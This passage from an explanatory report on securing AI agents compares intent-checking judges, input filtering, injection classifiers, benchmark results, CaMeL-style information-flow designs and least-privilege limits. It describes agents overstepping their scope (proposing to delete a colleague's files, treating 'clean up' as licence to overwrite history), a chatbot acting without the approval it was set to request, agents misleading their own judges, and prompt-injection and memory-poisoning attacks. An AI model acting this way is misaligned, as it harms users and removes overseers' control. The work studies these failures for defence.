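It then withholds the tool call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks.

Jia and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as both agent and judge. Under the most effective of three attacks, the attacker's success rate fell from 47.69% to 2.07%, and the share of user tasks completed rose from about 50% to 70%. The method was weakest in banking, where 6.25% of attacks still succeeded. They ran each task only once, and the attacks and the model date from 2024, so the results show that the method can work but are a poor guide to current error rates.

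The scoring rule is a more lasting problem. A planted instruction to send money to a stranger contributes nothing to a request to summarize a bill, so it scores zero. The subscription renewal does contribute to invoice processing, and any score above zero passes. Task Shield tests whether an action helps with the task, but the renewal should pass only if someone authorized it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that is instructed to treat whatever the coding agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorize deleting a batch of them.

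Another approach is to fix a plan, or a set of rules, before the agent reads any untrusted text. That text can then supply a value, such as an invoice amount, but can't add a step. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and DRIFT are research designs that work this way. According to Wang and colleagues, DRIFT derives rules from the user's request, checks actions against them and updates them during the task. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks what the tools and data involved may be used for. It achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation.

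Like a fixed workflow, such a plan would let the harness refuse the renewal without a judge. But some requests can't be planned in advance. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who says "Complete my to-do list tasks". The agent has to read the list to find out what the tasks are. A plan written beforehand would leave the tasks unspecified, and an attacker would want to supply them.

### Why the judgement is hard

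Even an ordinary request can leave unclear what an agent may change. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. Each task had an answer key listing the objects the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The key allowed only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the product's permission judge approved the deletion.

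The three judges approved 54%, 93% and 80% of such out-of-scope actions. These rates are less alarming than they look, because 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that was not in the request or anything the agent had read. The benchmark deliberately leaves the scope open. A stronger model can't recover a rule that nobody has stated, and switching to one did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

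Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files in a certain environment, owned by a certain person and belonging to a certain component. The judges now approved 8% of the same out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions may not be.

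Agents' actions in real deployments don't come labelled as authorized or unauthorized. Anthropic tested its judge on only 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, because each case required a model to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. Such cases may be scarce mostly because permissions are left unstated. Jing and colleagues wrote 200 cases in which the same operation was allowed or forbidden depending on the evidence supplied, such as whether a manager had withdrawn an approval. Three specialists labelled the cases independently and all agreed on 186. People can evidently recognize an unauthorized action fairly consistently when someone has written down what is authorized.

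An attacker, or the agent itself, can also mislead the judge. For example, an agent might write that an action is safe because the user approved it earlier, and the judge might accept this. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the judge in Codex into approving commands.

Judges also make mistakes when no one is misleading them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Yang and colleagues found a different problem in the Codex judge, which rates authorization and risk separately. It approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and medium risk, usually because the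 damage seemed small or reversible. Ordinary code could prevent such errors by refusing any action with a low authorization rating.

### What a narrow judge can do

Defenders of model-based judges reply that a judge doesn't need to be as capable as a careful human if it answers a narrow question from few inputs. Chrome's judge, the User Alignment Critic, sees a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the critic has less context but "a simpler job", since it only approves or rejects. A web page can still mislead the main agent, but its text can't reach the critic directly.

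Anthropic likewise removes the agent's own messages and all tool results before passing the history to its judge. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send stored passwords to a website, the judge receives the attempt but not the instruction, and nothing in the user's request explains the attempt. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the judge worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages led to the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

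A judge given narrow inputs may lack information it needs. For example, a command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name may appear only in an earlier tool result. In a test of ten model settings, Yang and colleagues found that judges missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they were given the scope but not the tool results, and 4% when they were given the tool results. As a compromise, ordinary code can look up the relevant fact and pass only that to the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the judge is now told whether the destination of some code is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

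The disagreement with Wang and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears. They reject a model as the final authority on what a user wants, but they accept that it can filter out clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions. A narrow judge is useful for that filtering, but much less useful for judging the renewal, which looks harmless.

### Whether products already check intent

The inventory of 21 products found no intent anchoring. In *The Perils of Agency*, 14 of the 35 IBM developers described action validation, but their validators mainly checked the quality of the agent's work, not whether an action matched the request.

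Claude Code's auto mode is harder to reconcile with the inventory's count of zero intent checks. Its judge reads the user's messages and the proposed action, and its instructions include rules for deciding what the user has authorized. This is an intent check in the ordinary sense. The inventory lists Claude Code's instruction files, approval requests, blocklist and sandbox, but not auto mode. The categories also overlap. Wang and colleagues note that Task Shield resembles runtime approval with a model in place of the person.

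The other two clear examples fell outside the inventory for simpler reasons. Chrome is not among the 21 products, and OpenAI released Codex's Auto-review in late April 2026, at about the time the inventory closed. Auto-review has a second agent review requests to leave the sandbox, considering both the user's intent and the likely harm. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

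A product may also use a judge without telling anyone. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it sometimes acted without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and a technical record marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why this happened, but it is clear that the chatbot did not ask for approval.

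Some products therefore check intent, and such checks have become more common since the inventory closed. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps, though enterprise customers would get notice first. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), also from August, described the alignment critic as part of Chrome's automated browsing. These changes weaken Wang and colleagues' claim that vendors have converged on human judgement, since some of the same vendors now let a model approve actions that a person used to approve.

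### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their judges, but Google has not. Parker describes automated attacks that engineers use to test Chrome's defences, but neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a success rate.

| Judge and source | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first version (Anthropic) | 52 real overreaching actions; 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
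| Claude Code, first version (Anthropic) | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, 2026 update (Anthropic) | 1,053 trials with a planted dangerous command | 11% | Not given |
| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Artificial overreaching actions | 9.7% | Not given |
| Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code (Yang and colleagues) | Operations tasks, scope unstated | 54%, 93%, 80% | 37%, 10%, 31% |
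| Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code (Yang and colleagues) | Same actions, scope stated | 8%, 20–26%, 20% | 2%, 3%, 2% |

The rates vary so much because the tests define harm differently. The planted commands were clearly dangerous. The operations tasks involved ordinary commands aimed at the wrong object, and the judge could often recognize the mistake only if someone had stated the rule. The subscription renewal is more like the operations tasks, so a company worried about that kind of error shouldn't rely on the figure for planted commands.

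Some of the numbers are also imprecise. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The same judge can reach different verdicts on the same action. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's judge three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

A judge that isn't working can also have a low miss rate. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's judge a stronger model, the judge missed only one of the 24. But the new model had refused all 197 requests that reached the judge's second, more careful stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. Anyone who reports a miss rate should therefore also report the false positive rate and count refusals separately.

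Testing whether a judge stops prompt injection requires a comparison without the judge. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so there were few left for the judge to stop. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex is better evidence that a judge helps, since Auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

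### Ten bad actions among 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten are out of scope. The judge misses 20% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,990. These figures are invented but not far from those Anthropic first published.

| | Judge flags | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| In scope | about 50 | about 9,940 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 58 | about 9,942 | 10,000 |

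The judge catches eight out-of-scope actions, misses two and raises about 50 false alarms. Only 8 of its 58 flags, or 14%, are correct, even though it judges 99.5% of the legitimate actions correctly. There are so many legitimate actions that even this small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. About 62% of the same judge's flags would be correct if 100 actions were out of scope, but less than 2% would be if only one were.

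The effect of the false alarms depends on how the harness handles them. If it asks a person about every flag, 50 of the 58 interruptions are unnecessary, and approval fatigue becomes a risk. Claude Code instead tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. It brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

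Retries also give a bad action more chances to get through. If an agent proposes the same forbidden action in three different forms, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge's errors on similar actions are unlikely to be fully independent, but it could still be well above 20%.

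A team can reduce false alarms by sending fewer actions to the judge. Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The judge reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, reviewing 720 actions would produce about four false alarms, compared with 50 if the judge reviewed all 10,000. However, the judge never sees out-of-scope actions that stay within the sandbox. The snapshot also doesn't show how many verdicts were right, so it is evidence of the judge's workload but not its accuracy.

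Adding a second judge might catch the two misses, but it can also block legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues tried this on 1,215 access requests drawn from public examples for two permission systems. The first model had wrongly approved one request. A second model, whose agreement was also required, removed that error but rejected 171 legitimate requests.

### How intent validation rates

Engineers can measure how well a judge of actions works. They can specify its inputs, its possible verdicts and what happens when it fails, and OpenAI has published the code for its version. Two engineers might disagree about whether an action "serves the user's goal", but they would disagree less about whether the user had named the payee, the amount and the type of commitment. Most of the improvement Yang and colleagues found came from writing down that kind of detail. A team can then estimate both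 error rates on its own tasks, preferably with some harmless-looking mistakes like the renewal in the test set.

The rating depends on the team continuing to test, because attackers can adapt. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared successful attacks on auto mode with Anthropic, which strengthened the judge against them. Across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this type of system to provide deterministic guarantees. They also note that a model hiding its purpose could make a harmful request look innocent.

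Each review adds a model call, but a judge can save a lot of time compared with asking a person. OpenAI's internal Codex sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

The national agencies' request that a system ensure it "correctly interprets intent" is aspirational, because no agreed test shows that a system has done this. When the relevant rule exists only in the user's head, there is nothing to test against. Some narrower versions are enforceable, such as a fixed plan that ordinary code checks or a payment tool that accepts only approved invoice numbers. Anthropic's "hard denies", a category of actions its judge should never approve, are only measurable, because a model still has to recognize that an action belongs to the category.

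## Filtering the text an agent reads

Input sanitization is meant to deal with the supplier's PDF before the model reads it, while a judge reviews the actions the model proposes afterward. The advice to sanitize inputs comes from ordinary software, where careful input handling has made a once common attack on databases rare.

### Why databases can keep data and commands apart

Programs usually query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose an accounts program lets a clerk type in a supplier's name and builds its query by joining the text of a command to find invoices with the name in quotation marks. Someone who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the name early, and the database will run the rest as a command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let someone read or change an entire database through one box on a web page.

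A parameterized query is more reliable than stripping dangerous characters from the name. The program first sends the command with an empty slot where the name belongs. SQL has a formal grammar, a complete set of rules for what counts as a command and what each part of it does, so the database can work out the command's structure before it receives any name. The program then sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value to search for. No name can alter the command, so nobody has to recognize an attack. If somebody types SQL into the box, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none.

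A language model has no separate slot for data. David C explains the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies behind the joint guidance. The model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from everything before it. This process does not distinguish commands from data.

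Chat models receive markers that show which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool. But *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software flattens these markers into the same sequence as everything else. The paper, adapted from the AI search company Perplexity's response to a request for information from the US standards body NIST, calls the boundaries between roles "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee".

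Natural language adds a problem that SQL doesn't have. "We have changed banks, please pay the account below" is a normal sentence in an honest supplier's invoice and an attack in a forged one. The wording may be identical, so even careful reading can't tell them apart, and someone has to check the account against another source.

David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and should instead reduce its likelihood and impact. The history of SQL injection is also a warning, because attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C's argument is convincing for a single model that receives trusted and untrusted text together, but it doesn't rule out separating the two outside the model, which some newer designs try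 to do.

### Checks on form and masking of personal data

The agencies ask for "robust" sanitization of all inputs but don't say how to test for robustness, so the request as worded is aspirational. However, it covers several components, and engineers can test some of them very well.

The simplest filter checks form. Ordinary code takes a file or a set of values and accepts it, rejects it or rebuilds it from the safe parts. For the invoice agent, code can require that the file is a PDF, that the invoice number follows the company's format and that the amount is a positive number in a known currency. Li and colleagues recommend similar checks on the values a model passes to a tool. These checks are enforceable because an engineer can write a test for each rule.

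Format checks miss hostile content that has the right form. Most invoices have a free-text description of the work, and an instruction to the agent is valid there. A false account number with the right number of digits also passes. But a field that accepts only twelve currency codes can't carry an instruction, so a team can improve its protection by giving the model as few free-text fields as the task allows.

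Masking replaces personal details in a text with placeholders, such as "customer 1" for a name. Ordinary code can keep the originals and restore them when a tool needs them. Deterministic rules can mask details in a fixed format, such as payment card numbers, which makes this part of masking enforceable. Names and addresses usually need a statistical model, whose accuracy is measurable. A team can label the personal details in a sample of its own documents, then count how many the software misses and how many harmless words it hides.

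Masking personal details won't stop a planted instruction, which may not contain any. It only limits what the agent can give away if it obeys, and may not do even that when the agent can infer the masked details. For example, masking the salary column in a personnel system would not stop the agent that Anthropic (2026) describes in its response to NIST, which has no access to that system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters.

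### Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore it

Marking adds a signal about where a document came from without changing its content. The harness might put the PDF's text between tags, or use "spotlighting", which changes the appearance of external text throughout, for example by putting an unusual character between words. David C reports that Microsoft researchers found such techniques made injection harder, and that even simple tags can help.

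An engineer can make the harness mark every tool result and stop a document from ending the marked section early by including the closing tag, and can test both. The engineer can also measure how marking affects the model's behaviour, but cannot guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted.

Developers can also train the model on conflicting instructions, rewarding it for giving priority to the developer, then the user, and for ignoring commands in tool results. The agent still reads the text containing the planted instruction, but ideally it behaves as though the instruction weren't there. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, this way against an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

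Training can give a model a tendency to follow instructions by priority, but other tendencies can work against it. Li and colleagues note that models give more weight to recent text and that ordinary training rewards them for complying with requests. In several evaluations, an instruction's tone and structure influenced models more than its official priority did. Many of those evaluations used trivial conflicts, such as whether to answer in capital letters, so a model that passes them might still follow an instruction to send money to a stranger.

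Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of what the model has learned to resist. A team can measure the resistance a model gained from training, but the result applies only to that model, so the team has to repeat the test when the vendor replaces it.

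### Classifiers that look for hostile instructions

A classifier scores how likely a document or tool result is to contain an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the text, remove the suspicious passage or warn the model. Some detectors measure how improbable the wording is, and others prompt a second model to assess the text. Meta and ProtectAI have trained specialized detectors. Researchers have also used signals from inside the main model as it processes the text.

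The crudest filter scans for known phrases. David C warns against this because attackers can always reword an instruction. A trained classifier can recognize wording that isn't on any list, but it still misses some attacks, and a text-only classifier will miss an instruction hidden in an image or a recording.

False positives are an even bigger problem here than for judges of actions, because an agent reads far more passages than it takes actions. At the 0.5% false positive rate assumed for the judge, a classifier would raise about 500 false alarms in 100,000 harmless passages. Dropping every flagged passage could lose hundreds of genuine invoices or emails. Li and colleagues add that even a short delay per check adds up over a task with many steps, which makes the heavier detectors impractical.

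Chu argues that filtering suits a model that takes one input and returns one output, but not an agent that keeps a memory between sessions. A supplier's document might lead the invoice agent to save a false note about payment terms and act on it weeks later. As Anthropic describes it, the filters have already checked the document by then, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted information. The harness can scan saved notes again when it retrieves them, but a short factual note may not look suspicious.

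Chu cites a 2025 experiment in which attackers used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers papers up to April 2026, tests attacks that carry over between sessions. A team can measure how well a classifier handles attacks within one session by counting misses and false alarms, but using one against attacks through memory remains aspirational until there is an agreed test.

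### Injection results from 2026

Many of the published figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. It worked with AI developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the US to build a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The planted instructions are meant to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or make unintended payments.

Anthropic published Gray Swan's results for Claude Fable 5.1 in the model's system card in September 2026. The test used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The chance of at least one success was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Anthropic's general blocking classifiers were on, but its filters for prompt injection were off. Nearly all the successful attacks happened when the agent operated a computer through its screen.

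OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within fifteen attempts for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on an almost identical set of 1,810 attacks. In Anthropic's comparison, published just before Astra's results, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any model from another developer, at 9.2%. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

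These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked across several models, and Anthropic left out models that the contests had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but a real attacker can tailor attacks too. In OpenAI's internal test, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, but the test has a similar weakness because its evaluations are based on GPT-Red, the same approach OpenAI used for training.

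Li and colleagues conclude that attackers can get around any single defence if they adapt to it sufficiently. Anthropic's card also includes tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios. Each table cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The models used extended reasoning in every test.

| Test | Model | No injection filter | With injection filter |
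|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 | 0.39%; 11 |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93%; 40 | 18.21%; 40 |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47%; 36 | 15.76%; 35 |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87%; 38 | 12.80%; 36 |
| Computer screen, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07%; 2 | 0.07%; 2 |

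Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. Against this attacker, the filter cut the success rate by about 80% on Opus 5 but only 19% on Sonnet 5. In the screen test it made no difference to Fable 5.1, though only two attacks had succeeded without it. A team therefore can't assume that the reduction measured on one model will hold for another.

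The coding results for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate classifier passes requests with cybersecurity content to Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups of requests may differ, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack. But it does suggest that the classifier made the product more vulnerable to an attack that another safeguard was meant to stop, which testers would have missed if they had tested each part separately.

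In a browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks first developed against an older model. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the successes were in ten of the scenarios. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on both its injection filter and its judge of actions. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and because the two safeguards were tested together, the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from the filter.

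New models soon make such figures out of date. In November, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the card for Fable 5.1's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A filter that misses 1% of attacks may seem adequate, but an attacker can usually send more than one. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt gets past the filter. The chance that the filter stops it is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter stops all *k* of them is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

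1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the risk at 1% over 100 attempts, the filter could miss only about one attack in 10,000. An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the model may not follow the instruction or access limits may contain the damage. The same formula gives the risk for the whole system if *p* is the chance that an attempt gets past every safeguard.

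Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. For Opus 5, with a success rate of 2.68% per attempt, it predicts at least one success in 99.6% of scenarios after 200 attempts, or practically all 40, but the weaker attacker succeeded in only 27. An older model shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and attackers had reached 78.6% of their targets by the 200th attempt. The formula predicts that level by the eighth attempt.

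One reason is that an average doesn't show how scenarios differ. Suppose attacks never work in half the scenarios and work 2% of the time in the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts in each scenario the attacker has succeeded in about 43% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had a 1% chance. Repetition also helps the attacker less when the attempts are alike. If a hundred attempts are small variations of one idea, as Zorz suggests can happen in red-team collections, a filter that recognizes the idea may stop them all.

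An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Attackers can also send the same email to a thousand companies that use the same agent. The results would be closely linked, so perhaps none or nearly all of the agents would obey it. But failed attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks, which gives a team a chance to notice them early.

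The formula is therefore useful for a rough estimate but can't replace a test with many attempts. Buyers should ask vendors for both the attacker's success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. With the stronger attacker, the filter reduced the success rate per attempt on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

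### Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

Engineers can also accept that the model will sometimes obey hostile text and make sure that such text never reaches the part of the system that chooses actions. This resembles a parameterized query, in which the program fixes the command before filling in the values. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that fixes a plan in advance, uses two models for this. For the invoice agent, it could work as follows.

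1. A privileged model receives only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that fetches the approved invoices, extracts an amount from each, looks up the supplier's bank account and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary code runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires reading a PDF, a quarantined model does the reading. It has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount.
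4. The software labels that value as coming from the supplier's PDF, and the label stays with anything calculated from it.
5. Before the payment, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The policy might say that the account number must come from the company's supplier register and that the amount must match the purchase order.

An instruction in the PDF's small print to pay a different account won't work, because the privileged model never reads it and the quarantined model can't make payments. Even if the quarantined model returns the attacker's account number, the number is labeled as coming from the PDF, so the policy rejects it.

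Following labels in this way is called information-flow control. It can also protect confidentiality, for example with a rule that figures from the payroll file may not be emailed to anyone outside the company. It tracks where information came from and restricts where it may go, but doesn't check whether it is true. A forged invoice could still lead the quarantined model to return an inflated amount, which would be paid unless the policy compared it with the purchase order.

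David C describes a simpler rule that came out of an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. An agent that reads email from strangers would have no access to privileged tools. The rule is easy to understand and enforce, but the invoice agent could no longer make payments once it opened a supplier's PDF. CaMeL's division of labour is meant to avoid that loss.

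These defenses appear to reduce task completion moderately, although the available figures leave some uncertainty. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks, so the defense reduced completion by at most 23 percentage points, and probably by less, because an undefended agent would also have failed some of the tasks.

A newer version, Multi-CaMeL, extends the approach to agents that pass work to one another. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark*, no attack succeeded against it on a test set for groups of agents. On a separate benchmark, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system that protected each agent individually. The drop could be larger when compared with a system that has no defence.

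Adoption faces larger obstacles than this loss. Someone has to specify which sequences of actions are legitimate, and Li and colleagues consider this an open problem for agents that accept new and complex requests. Specifying them is manageable for invoices, where the steps rarely change, but much harder for requests like the to-do list, which the agent has to read before it knows its tasks.

The labels also require work throughout a company's systems. Each tool has to report where its data came from, and someone has to write a policy for each sensitive action and update it when the business changes. A summary of ten documents also carries the restrictions of all ten, so strict policies may leave the agent unable to send it to anyone. The work required may partly explain why the inventory of 21 products found no trust labeling, though the inventory has no evidence about the reason.

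Engineers can enforce the separation. To test it, an engineer can plant an instruction in a PDF, have the quarantined model return whatever the attacker wants, and confirm that the payment program gains no new step and that the policy rejects the false account. A team can also measure how accurately the quarantined model extracts amounts by comparing them with invoices that people have already checked.

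## Limiting what an agent can access

A design like CaMeL stops a supplier's PDF from adding steps to the invoice agent's plan. Access limits apply to an agent's actions whatever the cause, including hostile text, a misread request or a bad guess. The principle behind these limits, least privilege, dates from 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *SkillScope* (2026) adapts this definition to agents.

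To apply the principle of least privilege, someone has to decide which privileges the job needs, and some component has to refuse everything else. Deciding which privileges are needed is much harder with an agent than with ordinary software, whose code fixes in advance what it will try to do.

### Forty permissions for a task that needs three

An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the access it needs can change during a task. The invoice agent may start with only the accounting system, find that a purchase order is missing and then need the mailbox to ask for it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that access policies written by hand soon become inadequate because an agent's plans change with new facts and clarifications. A company that doesn't want work to stop whenever the agent needs more access gives it a standing grant, a set of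 permissions that it holds all the time and that has to cover every task it might receive.

Suppose an agent has one grant of 40 permissions for all its tasks, and today's task uses 3, leaving 92.5% unused. If an attacker uses hostile text to take over the agent during the task, the attacker can use all 40. Adding a new kind of task tends to increase the number of unused permissions during existing tasks, because the grant must include every permission that any task needs.

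Those figures are invented, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a similar real setup. A coding assistant with a common type of GitHub access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (code project) the user can reach. To summarize the open issues of one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private ones. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after might concern a different repository.

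People and ordinary programs also have more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. Most of that excess does no harm because nobody uses it, but a sentence in a document can be enough to make an agent use a forgotten permission.

The unused share measures the size of a grant but not how dangerous it is. The 37 unused permissions might only open holiday calendars, while one of the three in use might allow payments to any account. *OverAct* (2026) instead measures what an agent does with its access, dividing the number of tools the agent called by the number the task needed. An agent that called only the three tools it needed scores a perfect 1, even if it had access to 40.

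### Testing whether a permission is necessary

Engineers can use activity logs to find permissions to remove. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers an analyzer that lists access an agent has not used. AWS still recommends regular reviews by people, because an unused permission may be necessary for upcoming work. Logs can also make an unnecessary permission look necessary if an agent regularly uses a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often choose such tools, sometimes after a weaker one has failed temporarily.

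Removing a permission and seeing what breaks gives better evidence of whether an agent needs it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) automates this for coding agents with a five-step test. It tests the rule files that tell an agent how to work on a project, which an attacker can also use to request extra access.

1. A language model translates the rule file into separate permissions, such as reading a certain archive or connecting to a certain server.
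2. The agent does a coding task in a sandbox with all of those permissions, and functional tests check the resulting program.
3. Aletheia restores the project to its original state, removes one permission and runs the same task again. The agent still sees the instruction that asks for the permission.
4. If both programs pass the tests and the removal really reduced the agent's access, Aletheia reports the permission as unnecessary.
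5. It puts the permission back and repeats the test with the next one.

If *C* is the full set-up and *C*⁻ᵖ is the same set-up without permission *p*, then *p* is unnecessary for the task when

Pass(*C*) and Pass(*C*⁻ᵖ) and Access(*C*⁻ᵖ) ⊊ Access(*C*).

The last condition requires the restricted agent to be able to do strictly less, because permissions overlap. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder, so a passing test would prove nothing about that file.

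In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Renaming the function doesn't require that connection, so Aletheia flags the rule file.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 3.5%. On the harmless files, a test took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. A file that requests *n* permissions needs *n* + 1 runs, so the cost rises with the number of permissions.

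The perfect detection rate is partly due to the task. Every run used the same small renaming job, which needs very little access, so an unrelated upload stands out. Real development work might include a legitimate upload, and Shi and colleagues accept that a permission this task doesn't need may be useful for another. A failed run also doesn't prove that a permission is necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

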